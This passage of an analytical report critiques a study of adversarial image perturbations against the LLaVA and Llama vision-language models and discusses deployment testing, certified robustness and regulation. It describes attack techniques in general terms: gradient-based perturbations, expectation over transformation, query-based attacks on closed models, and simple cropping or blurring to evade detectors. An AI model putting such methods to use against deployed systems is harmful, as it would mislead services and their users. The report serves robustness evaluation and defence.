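The totals still limit what the missing counts can be. At 2/255, LLaVA's right answers fell from 437 to 402, a net loss of 35. If no wrong answer became right, the half-width of the interval around the 7.0-point drop is 2.2 points. If all 63 of LLaVA's original wrong answers became right, 98 right answers must have become wrong, and the half-width is 4.9 points. The interval stays above zero even then, so the drop is statistically significant whatever the missing counts are.

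Llama's totals are less conclusive because it had 286 wrong answers that could have improved. Its 6.6-point drop at 2/255 also has a half-width of 2.2 points if nothing improved. The drop would stop being significant only if at least 126 answers had improved, a quarter of all the questions. It is hard to believe that such a small perturbation would correct that many answers, so Llama's drop is very probably real too.

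### Is Llama more robust?

The next table subtracts Llama's drop from LLaVA's, so a positive gap means Llama's drop was smaller. The half-widths are calculated assuming that no answers improved and that the two models' losses were unrelated. The intervals would be wider if some answers improved, and narrower if the models tended to fail on the same questions.

| Budget | Gap between drops, points | 95% half-width, points | Share of clean accuracy LLaVA lost, % | Share Llama lost, % |
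|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 15.4 |
| 4/255 | −3.6 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 24.3 |
| 8/255 | −1.4 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| 16/255 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| 128/255 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 22.9 | 12.6 |
| 255/255 | 25.8 | 5.0 | 41.2 | 24.5 |

Up to 16/255, the results give no reason to prefer either model. The gap at 2/255 is only two questions. The gaps at 4/255 and 16/255 just exceed their half-widths, but they favor different models, and neither is significant after correcting for testing six budgets. Even without that correction, four improved answers across the two models would make the 4/255 gap insignificant, and 13 would do the same for the 16/255 gap. Averaged over the four small budgets, LLaVA lost 8.2 points and Llama lost 8.35.

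Llama lost a larger share of its clean accuracy than LLaVA did at all four small budgets. At 4/255, Llama lost about a quarter of its right answers, net of any gains, and LLaVA lost about a thirteenth. If few answers improved, the difference is also well beyond sampling error at 8/255, but not at 16/255. Someone who preferred this measure could call LLaVA more robust to small perturbations based on the same data.

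Sampling error can't explain why LLaVA lost 14.6 points more at 128/255. The half-width of the confidence interval for that gap would be 13.5 points even with the largest possible number of improved answers in both models and the least favourable overlap between their errors.

But part of the gap arises because the attack became less effective against Llama as its budget grew. Llama scored 32.4% at 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. If both tests used the same questions, the attack worked on at least 25 of them at 4/255 but failed on them with 32 times the budget, which still allowed the smaller perturbations. Reusing those perturbations would make Llama's drop at least 10.4 points instead of 5.4, and the gap between the measured drops would shrink to 9.6 points.

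The remaining gap is weak evidence about robustness. A perturbation budget of 128/255 is large enough to erase the image, and LLaVA's accuracy had much further to fall because its clean accuracy was more than twice Llama's. LLaVA also stayed more accurate than Llama at every budget, by 20 points at 255/255, although Fox and colleagues think the likely reason is how they set up Llama.

### Two misleading clean scores

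Fox and colleagues compare Llama's 42.8% with the 75.2% that Meta reports. The difference is about 15 standard errors, so an unlucky draw of questions can't explain it. They attribute it mainly to their own implementation, such as the prompt wording, image preparation or generation settings.

It is also unclear which version of Llama they ran. They call it "Llama 3.2 Vision-8B-2", but Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, lists only versions with 11 and 90 billion parameters. They probably ran the smaller one, because Fox and colleagues describe a model built around an 8-billion-parameter language model.

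The 11B model comes in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to follow requests. DeepBenchmark's *Llama 3.2 11B Instruct* lists the 75.2% as the instruction-tuned version's score on the VQA v2 test questions. The software company Modular lists 66.8% for the base version on the validation questions. Even if Fox and colleagues ran the base version, their score is 24 points, or 11 standard errors, below the listed one.

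Number format is another possible cause. Meta's sample code loads Llama in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can hold much larger numbers than the float16 that Fox and colleagues used. If some of the model's internal values were too large for float16, its answers would have been worse on clean images too. This is an inference from the two set-ups, and running the model on clean images in each format would test it.

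LLaVA's clean score, by contrast, looks too high. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 75.5% for the same 13-billion-parameter model on VQA v2, 12 points or eight standard errors lower. The most likely reason is this study's scoring rule. An answer that only one person in ten gave earns full credit in this study, but 0.3 under the official rule. The substring test adds more credit by accepting "man" when the human answer is "woman".

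The two models' published scores, 75.2% and 75.5%, are almost equal, although they come from different sets of questions. In this study the models are 45 points apart, so the set-up probably created the gap. The contrast between an accurate but fragile LLaVA and an inaccurate but robust Llama depends on that gap, so it can't support the conclusion that robustness and benchmark performance diverge.

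The fault probably changed both Llama's clean accuracy and its measured drop, which weakens Fox and colleagues' argument that the low baseline matters less because they measured each model's drop from its own clean score. Suppose the fault spoiled 43% of Llama's right answers at random, whether or not the image was perturbed. An accuracy of 75.2% would then appear as 42.8%, and a true drop of 18.3 points would appear as 10.4.

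The distortion would be worse if the fault kept Llama from using the pictures properly. *Generating Question Relevant Captions to Aid Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that a model given only the questions scored 44.26% on VQA v2, with 67% on yes/no questions, 32% on number questions and 27% on the rest. Llama scored slightly lower overall, even with the pictures and a more generous scoring rule.

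Llama must have made some use of the images, because a change of four brightness levels lowered its score by 10 points. The study has no baseline without images for either model, so we can't tell how much Llama used them. A small drop could mean that Llama resisted the attack or that it was already mostly guessing.

### Why did LLaVA keep half its accuracy?

The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly at 255/255, a limit that lets the attacker replace the image with any other. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the 7-billion-parameter version's score to 2.9% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. Both versions use the same CLIP encoder, so the larger language model is unlikely to explain the 80-point difference at 4/255. At 8/255, Fox and colleagues lowered the 13-billion-parameter version's score by 8.4 points with access to the whole model, while Cui and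 colleagues lowered it by 14 points by attacking only the encoder.

The attack was therefore weak, but the paper is not detailed enough to show why. The following explanations are inferences from its description of the method.

The attack may have maximized the wrong loss. Fox and colleagues introduce PGD in general terms with a loss that depends on the right answer, but the loss in the formula for their own attack depends only on the model, the image and the prompt. This may be only a slip in the notation. But if the code scored how well the model predicted the text of the question, PGD would have made the question look improbable and changed the answer only as a side effect. This would explain why accuracy fell so slowly, from 80.4% at a budget of 2/255 to 76.8% at 16/255.

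The small number of steps is a second possible explanation, mainly at small budgets. At 2/255, the attack took only five steps per question, which gave it few chances to correct its direction. That came to 2,500 iterations per model for 500 questions, while the Robust CLIP protocol allows up to 400,000 for the same number. The step sizes were adequate. At 2/255, five steps of half a brightness level are enough to reach the edge of the budget, and at 255/255 a pixel could cross the full range in 16 of its 30 steps.

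Low precision probably contributed less. Fox and colleagues used 16-bit precision throughout, which Waseda and colleagues report weakens an attack. But Schlarmann and colleagues also used 16-bit attacks for the easier questions, and this would have saved little time if such attacks could lower LLaVA's accuracy by only a few points.

The scoring rule also raises every attacked score. When the ten people disagreed on a yes/no question, both "yes" and "no" count as right, so the attack succeeds only if the model gives some other answer. A vague or rambling answer also has a good chance of containing one of the ten human answers.

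At 255/255, lenient scoring and guessing may explain most of LLaVA's 51.4% score. The attack probably ruined the image without steering LLaVA towards wrong answers, so LLaVA would have answered from the question alone.

The study also doesn't compare the attack with random noise. At 2/255, random noise is usually harmless, so the computed direction probably mattered. At 128/255, random noise would badly damage a picture and might have lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 20 points without any attack.

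### One subset or several?

Fox and colleagues describe their sample in two incompatible ways. In the methods, they write that a script draws "reproducible subsets across runs", which suggests that every run used the same 500 questions. In the results, they write that each run used a newly drawn subset, and that this is why Llama's clean accuracy was 41.6% in the 255/255 run, which they had to restart after an interruption, and 42.8% in the others.

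The scores are evidence that the study did not draw new questions for every run. Llama's clean accuracy was exactly 42.8% in five runs. With new questions each time, it would typically vary by about 2 points, and the chance of all five runs scoring exactly 42.8% would be less than one in a million. Either those five runs used the same questions, or Fox and colleagues measured the clean score once and reused it.

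The second possibility would change the margins of error, because the comparison would no longer be paired if the clean and perturbed images came from different questions. LLaVA's drop at 2/255 would be 7.0 ± 4.5 points, and Llama's would be 6.6 ± 6.0. Both intervals would still be above zero, though Llama's only barely. Llama's 5-point recovery between 4/255 and 128/255 would have a margin of error of 5.9 points, so chance could explain it.

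Fox and colleagues treat the small difference between 41.6% and 42.8% as evidence that their baseline is statistically consistent. But at this accuracy, two independent samples of 500 images would usually agree to within 6 points, so a 1.2-point difference is weak evidence. A fault that lowered Llama's score by 30 points in every run would leave the two scores just as close.

### What the published results can support

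Fox and colleagues published the study in the journal IEEE Access in 2025. They posted the preprint on 19 December 2025 and had not revised it by February 2026. The *LLM Security Database*, a catalogue from the security-testing company Promptfoo, lists the attack as a vulnerability and repeats its settings, but records no independent reproduction.

Counting how many answers changed in each direction would settle the remaining questions about sampling error. The larger uncertainties concern the attack, the scoring and Llama's set-up, so resolving them would require new runs. The table sorts the study's main claims, and three conclusions a reader might draw from its figures, by how well the published numbers support them.

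| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations lower LLaVA's accuracy | Supported | The drop at 2/255 is significant for any possible pattern of changed answers |
| Small perturbations lower Llama's accuracy | Supported, for this set-up | Only an implausible number of improved answers would make the drop at 2/255 insignificant |
| LLaVA loses more points than Llama at 128/255 | Supported, for this attack | The gap of 14.6 points exceeds the widest possible margin if the comparison is paired |
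| Llama is more robust at budgets up to 16/255 | Unsupported | The average drops are almost equal, and Llama loses a larger share of its accuracy |
| Llama is more robust at large budgets | Unsupported | Llama had less accuracy to lose, and the attack on it got weaker as the budget grew |
| Robustness need not go with benchmark accuracy | Unsupported | The models' published benchmark scores are nearly equal |
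| LLaVA keeps about 80% accuracy in the worst case at 4/255 | Unsupported | A stronger attack left the smaller LLaVA with 0.0% |
| Llama's design or training data makes it more robust | Untestable | The two models differ in encoder, connector, language model and training data all at once |
| The large-budget attacks do more damage than random noise | Untestable | The study has no random-noise condition |

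## What must a vulnerability finding show before it can guide deployment?

A vulnerability finding can guide deployment if researchers tested the system people will use, on the images it receives or against an attacker it is likely to face. Someone also has to estimate how often such images arrive and how much harm an error does. Most studies report only the drop in accuracy, and at least one of the other two estimates is often more uncertain.

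### From an accuracy drop to a daily cost

Suppose a service reads 100,000 images a day. About 2% are blurred, and blur lowers accuracy by 8 points, close to the average loss that Saxena and colleagues measured for mild glass blur. The number of extra errors per day is

$$100{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.08=160.$$

Suppose also that the 8 points come from a test with a 95% interval of 5.5 to 10.5 points. The extra errors then range from 110 to 210. The 2%, however, is a guess by staff who have never counted, and the true share could be between 0.5% and 5%, which gives a range of 40 to 400 extra errors. A test with four times as many questions would narrow the first range to about 135 to 185 but leave the second unchanged, so the next measurement should be of the images the service receives.

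Staff can make this measurement in less than three hours by looking at 2,000 randomly chosen images for five seconds each. If 40 are blurred, the interval for the share of blurred images is 1.4% to 2.6%, or about 110 to 210 extra errors. The images should come from many days and many customers, because a single customer with a dirty lens could otherwise distort the result.

Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose the service could ask people to retake a photograph whenever software detects blur. The software catches 90% of blurred images and wrongly flags 3% of sharp ones, and every retaken photograph is sharp. If 2% of images are blurred, the service would send 4,740 requests a day and avoid 144 errors, or about 33 requests per avoided error.

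| Blurred share | Accuracy drop, points | Extra errors a day | Retake requests per avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5 | 110 | 48 |
| 2% | 8 | 160 | 33 |
| 2% | 10.5 | 210 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 8 | 40 | 95 |
| 5% | 8 | 400 | 20 |

If an error is as bad as 50 retake requests, the filter is worthwhile at every accuracy drop in the interval, so measuring the drop more precisely would not change the decision. The decision could still depend on the share of images that are blurred, because the filter is no longer worthwhile when that share is below about 1.1%.

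Human checks reduce the cost further. With $N$ images a day, a share $s$ of altered images, an accuracy drop $d$, a share $h$ of errors that people catch in time and an average cost $c$ for each remaining error, the daily cost is

$$N\times s\times d\times(1-h)\times c.$$

The laboratory test estimates only $d$, and only for the kind of blur and question tested. A service that reads serial numbers might lose far more than 8 points because its task depends on fine detail.

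Benchmark summaries can't replace the share $s$. Saxena and colleagues report a "severe-failure rate" of 9.8% for the smallest InternVL3.5 model on MMBench, which means that the model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in 13 of the 133 settings. This is a percentage of settings, not of images. A service could have none of these failures if it never receives images altered in those ways, or have them constantly if its own software enlarges every picture badly.

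Running the model on real inputs measures the share and the drop together. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing consecutive clinical cases, which include unclear presentations as well as textbook ones. For an image service, consecutive images would also include blur as often as it naturally occurs. The primer also describes silent deployment, a testing stage between retrospective benchmarks and randomised trials, in which the model usually processes live cases while nobody acts on its answers.

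Estimating $c$ requires a record of the errors' consequences. McKinney and colleagues describe a hospital deployment in which physicians reviewed AI-generated discharge summaries and recorded each error's type and the severity and likelihood of the harm it could cause. With records like these, an operator can count a misread dose separately from a misspelt street name.

### Testing the deployed system

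A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, so McKinney and colleagues advise evaluators to specify a locked version instead of one that the developer keeps updating. An operator who accepts automatic updates would need to repeat the test after each update.

Compressing the model itself can also change the result. Quantised models store their weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones, so that they can run on phones and other small devices. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a quantised model inherits the weaknesses of the original, and its lower precision makes it less robust to attacks. Testing only the full model could therefore overestimate the robustness of the version on a phone.

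The test should also use the same settings as the service. McKinney and colleagues suggest making a model's answers less random for most healthcare uses, whereas Miller advises against doing so just to make scores vary less. The two recommendations are compatible if the hospital uses the same setting in practice and in the test.

Resizing can weaken a perturbation, but it gives little protection against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose software shrinks a photograph from 3,024 × 3,024 to 336 × 336 pixels by averaging blocks of 9 × 9. If a perturbation shifts each of the 81 values in a block up or down at random by 4 brightness steps, the average typically moves by only 4/9 of a step. An attacker who knows the block size can shift all 81 values in the same direction, which moves the average by the full 4 steps. Attackers can also prepare for changes they can't predict exactly by using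 expectation over transformation, a technique described by Vassilev and colleagues that keeps a perturbation effective across many angles and viewpoints.

Human checks need testing too. Someone who looks at the picture will usually interpret it correctly despite an imperceptible perturbation, but someone who only reads the model's fluent answer has no reason to suspect an error. If the system asks for a check only when the model is unsure, confident mistakes will get through. Software that detects attacks is not an easy substitute. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial images is as hard as classifying them robustly.

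The threat model has to match what an attacker can control in deployment. Someone who uploads a photograph for an insurance claim can alter every pixel in the file, so a study with a perturbation budget is relevant. Someone standing in front of a security camera can change only the scene, for example with a printed pattern or unusual glasses, so tests of physical objects are more relevant.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. White-box results apply directly to a service built on an open model if the attacker can identify the model. Against a closed model, an attacker can transfer perturbations from another model or learn from repeated queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. For the service with 100,000 images a day, that many queries is less than 1% of one day's traffic, so the operator would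 need per-user query limits to notice the attack.

### Restricting, approving and choosing

One reproducible failure can justify a restriction. If an altered receipt makes an agent pay the wrong account, the operator does not need to estimate how often this would happen before requiring a person to approve payments. The failure should recur on repeated runs of the deployed set-up, but not when the agent is given the original receipt or one with random noise of the same strength as the alteration. If the agent also fails on those, it may simply be bad at reading receipts, which could call for a different remedy.

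Approving a system requires an upper limit on its failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. With one failure it needs about 4,740 trials, and with two it needs about 6,300. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the limit looks acceptable lowers the true confidence below 95%.

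Even a limit of 0.1% allows 100 failures a day in a service that processes 100,000 images daily. No current vision-language model could meet that limit for all wrong answers, since the best clean accuracy in VLM-RobustBench is about 91%. The limit therefore has to apply to a specific harmful error, such as reading a dose as ten times too large. The trials also need to come from about 3,000 separate cases, not from ten photographs of each of 300 prescriptions.

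Choosing between two models requires a paired test with enough power. If the models disagree on 15% of questions and a difference of 3 points would matter, the test needs about 1,300 questions. McKinney and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size before the study from the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter.

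The more robust model is not always the better choice. Here is an invented comparison for the same service:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sharp images | 90% | 89% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 72% | 82% |
| Errors on 98,000 sharp images | 9,800 | 10,780 |
| Errors on 2,000 blurred images | 560 | 360 |
| Total errors a day | 10,360 | 11,140 |

Blur lowers Model A's accuracy by 18 points and Model B's by only 7, but Model B makes 780 more errors a day because most images are sharp and it is less accurate on those. Model B becomes the better choice when more than about 9% of images are blurred, or when errors on blurred images are much more serious than other errors.

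Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting the accuracy of defences against their robustness. An operator can then discard any option that another one beats on both. Choosing between the remaining options, such as Models A and B, also requires knowing how often altered images arrive and how much harm the errors cause.

### Why can't random trials bound an adaptive attacker?

A limit on the failure rate estimated from random trials applies only if future cases resemble the tested ones. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for cases where the model fails.

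Suppose one in a million of the permitted perturbations of an image makes the model give a dangerous answer. If a tester tries 3,000 random perturbations, the chance of finding a dangerous one is 0.3%. The model would almost certainly pass, and the tester would report an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of perturbations that are dangerous. That limit is correct for random noise, but an attacker who follows the gradient might find a dangerous perturbation in a few dozen steps.

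Testing with real attacks is much better, but the resulting limit on the success rate applies only to the attacks tested. If one attack fails in all 3,000 attempts, its success rate on similar images is probably below 0.1%. An adaptive attacker would switch to a different attack, which can be far more effective. The TGA-ZSR encoder, for example, lost almost all its accuracy under a second attack.

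Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each independent attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Even a low success rate per image may be unacceptable if one success can empty an account and failed attempts carry no penalty.

Vassilev and colleagues still consider adversarial testing before deployment worthwhile, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack harder than most attackers are willing or able to manage. They suggest that high-stakes uses may need measures beyond testing. One option is to limit what the system can do after a wrong answer, for example by capping the payments an agent can make without approval.

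### What certified robustness could add

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit changes a model's answer to a particular question. It covers every attack within the limit, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues credit it to Lecuyer and colleagues, with later improvements by Cohen and colleagues. Software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, asks the model the same question about every copy and returns the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, the winning answer cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

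$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small change to the original only slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a clear majority in one can't become a minority in the other.

The length of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore weak against small changes spread across the whole picture. With $\sigma=0.25$, or about 64 brightness steps, and $p=0.99$, the radius $R$ is 0.58. A perturbation that changes all 338,688 values of a 336 × 336 picture by 4/255 has a length of 9.1, about 16 times the radius. The guarantee would cover a change of one brightness step in at most about 22,000 of the values.

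Certifying the full 4/255 with the same $p$ would take noise with a standard deviation of 3.9, nearly four times the whole brightness range, which would make any picture unrecognizable. Running the image through a separate denoising model first, as Vassilev and colleagues also describe, can help the main model answer at moderate noise levels, but it doesn't change the formula.

Certification also takes many model runs. Showing with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99 requires about 690 noisy copies of one image, all producing the same answer, which comes to about 344,000 runs for 500 questions. The method works only with answers that software can count as votes, such as "yes" and "no". Free-form descriptions would first need a rule for deciding which ones mean the same thing.

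If these drawbacks are acceptable, certification solves the problem with random trials. The proof covers every attack within the certified radius, so the random sample only has to represent the questions. Suppose researchers draw 500 random questions, and the smoothed model answers 300 of them correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The certified accuracy is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. An operator could then expect the model to stay correct on at least 56% of similar questions under any attack within a radius of 0.5.

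The guarantee does not cover stickers, cropping or heavy blur, which usually change an image by far more than the radius. Formal verification, another form of certification, analyses the network's calculations directly instead of using noisy copies. Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising but still limited by the computation it needs, its poor scaling and restrictions on the operations it can handle. Operators of vision-language models with billions of parameters can't currently rely on either method at the usual budgets.

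### Is a small demonstration enough?

Vassilev and colleagues come close to a precautionary position. They argue that there are so many powerful attacks that developers must design suitable mitigations before deploying AI systems in critical domains. They also point to the history of broken defences.

The best argument for acting on small demonstrations is that a safeguard can cost far less than the attack it prevents. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of €1 million, and human approval of large payments costs €5,000 a year. The approval step pays for itself if it prevents an attack with an annual probability above 0.5%. One working demonstration may be enough to make that probability credible, and a study of 5,000 images would add little. If the operator waits for evidence from real use, people could be harmed before it arrives. The operator might also record an attack as an ordinary mistake,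 because a person wouldn't notice an imperceptible perturbation.

The best-known phrase for the opposing view is the title of a 2023 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Vassilev and colleagues describe one of the paper's case studies, a commercial system that used images of web pages to detect phishing. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without computing any perturbations.

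People who try to fool identity checks also prefer simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else, mostly to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

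On this view, a laboratory attack gives little information about risk until someone shows that attackers have the access, the skill and a reason to use it. Spending on defences against computed perturbations may leave less money for detecting masks. Such defences can also reduce accuracy on clean images. The hardened encoder in the Robust CLIP study lost 6.2 points, which would mean about 6,200 extra errors a day in a service that processes 100,000 images daily.

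The phishing study, however, examined only images that had made the detector uncertain. It would have missed any computed perturbation that made the detector confidently wrong, so it can't show how often such attacks succeeded. It does show that simple attacks occur and that some of them at least confuse the detector.

It also makes corruption benchmarks more relevant to security than their designers may have intended. An attacker who blurs or bends a picture needs no gradients and no knowledge of the model. Such an attacker could cause the 25-point average loss by applying strong elastic distortion to every image. Trying several simple changes for each image and keeping the one that works would do more damage.

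The precautionary argument is stronger for cheap, reversible restrictions, such as human approval or a cap on payments. It is reasonable to demand evidence of exposure before taking expensive measures, especially ones that make the system worse for everyone else. After a single demonstration, an operator can add an approval step but wait for field data before replacing the encoder.

### Laws, standards and healthcare guidance

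Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of perturbation, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which plausibly include blurred or badly lit images. Where appropriate, their security measures must also address adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

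*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output. Non-adversarial robustness often concerns distribution shifts, where the data a deployed model receives differ from the data its developers had. A provider would need different tests for the two kinds of cause.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the current dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but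 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 15 requires providers' instructions for use to declare accuracy levels and the measures used, but it sets no sample size for those figures, and no perturbation budget or maximum failure rate. Under the same article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards could provide more specific numbers, but the 2026 amendment cites delays in preparing them as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

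In the NIST taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues define attacks, describe defences and call for tests with strong adaptive attacks. They deliberately do not say how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, and they recommend no acceptable level of risk because it depends on the application. Without such a level, nobody can calculate how many trials an approval would need. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that results from different papers are often not comparable because the papers use different assumptions and methods.

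The primer by McKinney and colleagues is the most specific about study design. It is an academic review of language models in healthcare, not a regulation or a guide to image perturbations. It recommends that researchers set their hypotheses and, where suitable, their pass marks in advance, compare models on the same cases, and repeat runs when answers vary. It also recommends testing at more than one hospital and checking results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It gives no standard sample size either, because the right size depends on the question and on how much the results vary.

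Following this advice for medical images would mean testing models on scans from several hospitals, with the artefacts their machines actually produce. The seven artificial corruptions in MediMeta-C can show that a model is fragile, but not how often a particular hospital's scanner produces a similar image or whether a radiologist would catch the resulting error.

### What do developers' own tests cover?

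System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cover many kinds of failure, and a good result on one kind can't replace a test of another. Anthropic's summary of agent safety tests for Claude Opus 5 lists malicious use, influence operations and resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). An agent that resists every prompt injection could still misread a blurred invoice.

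OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes, in discussing the limits of its alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same is true of image tests, so a developer's report of no failures is useful to an operator only if it gives the number of trials, the kinds of images and the strength of any attack.

Outside measurements also go out of date quickly. The drops that Li and colleagues measured for Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, whose vision encoders and training may differ. An operator who wants to use a newer model would need results for that exact version, from the developer or from a new test.

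### What should a study report?

Many journals already require reporting checklists. McKinney and colleagues point to TRIPOD-LLM for medical studies of language models and FLAIR for radiology. For a study of image perturbations, a short list could be:

- The number of questions and of separate images, and how many the researchers excluded.
- The population that the items came from and the method of selection, including any screening with other models.
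- Accuracy on clean images, on altered images and without images, with the exact scoring rule.
- The number of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right in each condition, or preferably the score for every question.
- A 95% interval for each accuracy drop and for each difference between models, adjusted if several questions share an image.
- For corruptions, the software and settings, with example images that an operator can compare with those the service receives.
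- For attacks, the attacker's goal and access, the budget, the loss, the number of iterations and the numerical precision. The study should also give results with more iterations, a larger budget, a different attack and random noise of the same size.
- The exact model version, the date of the test, the prompt, the generation settings, and any quantisation or resizing.
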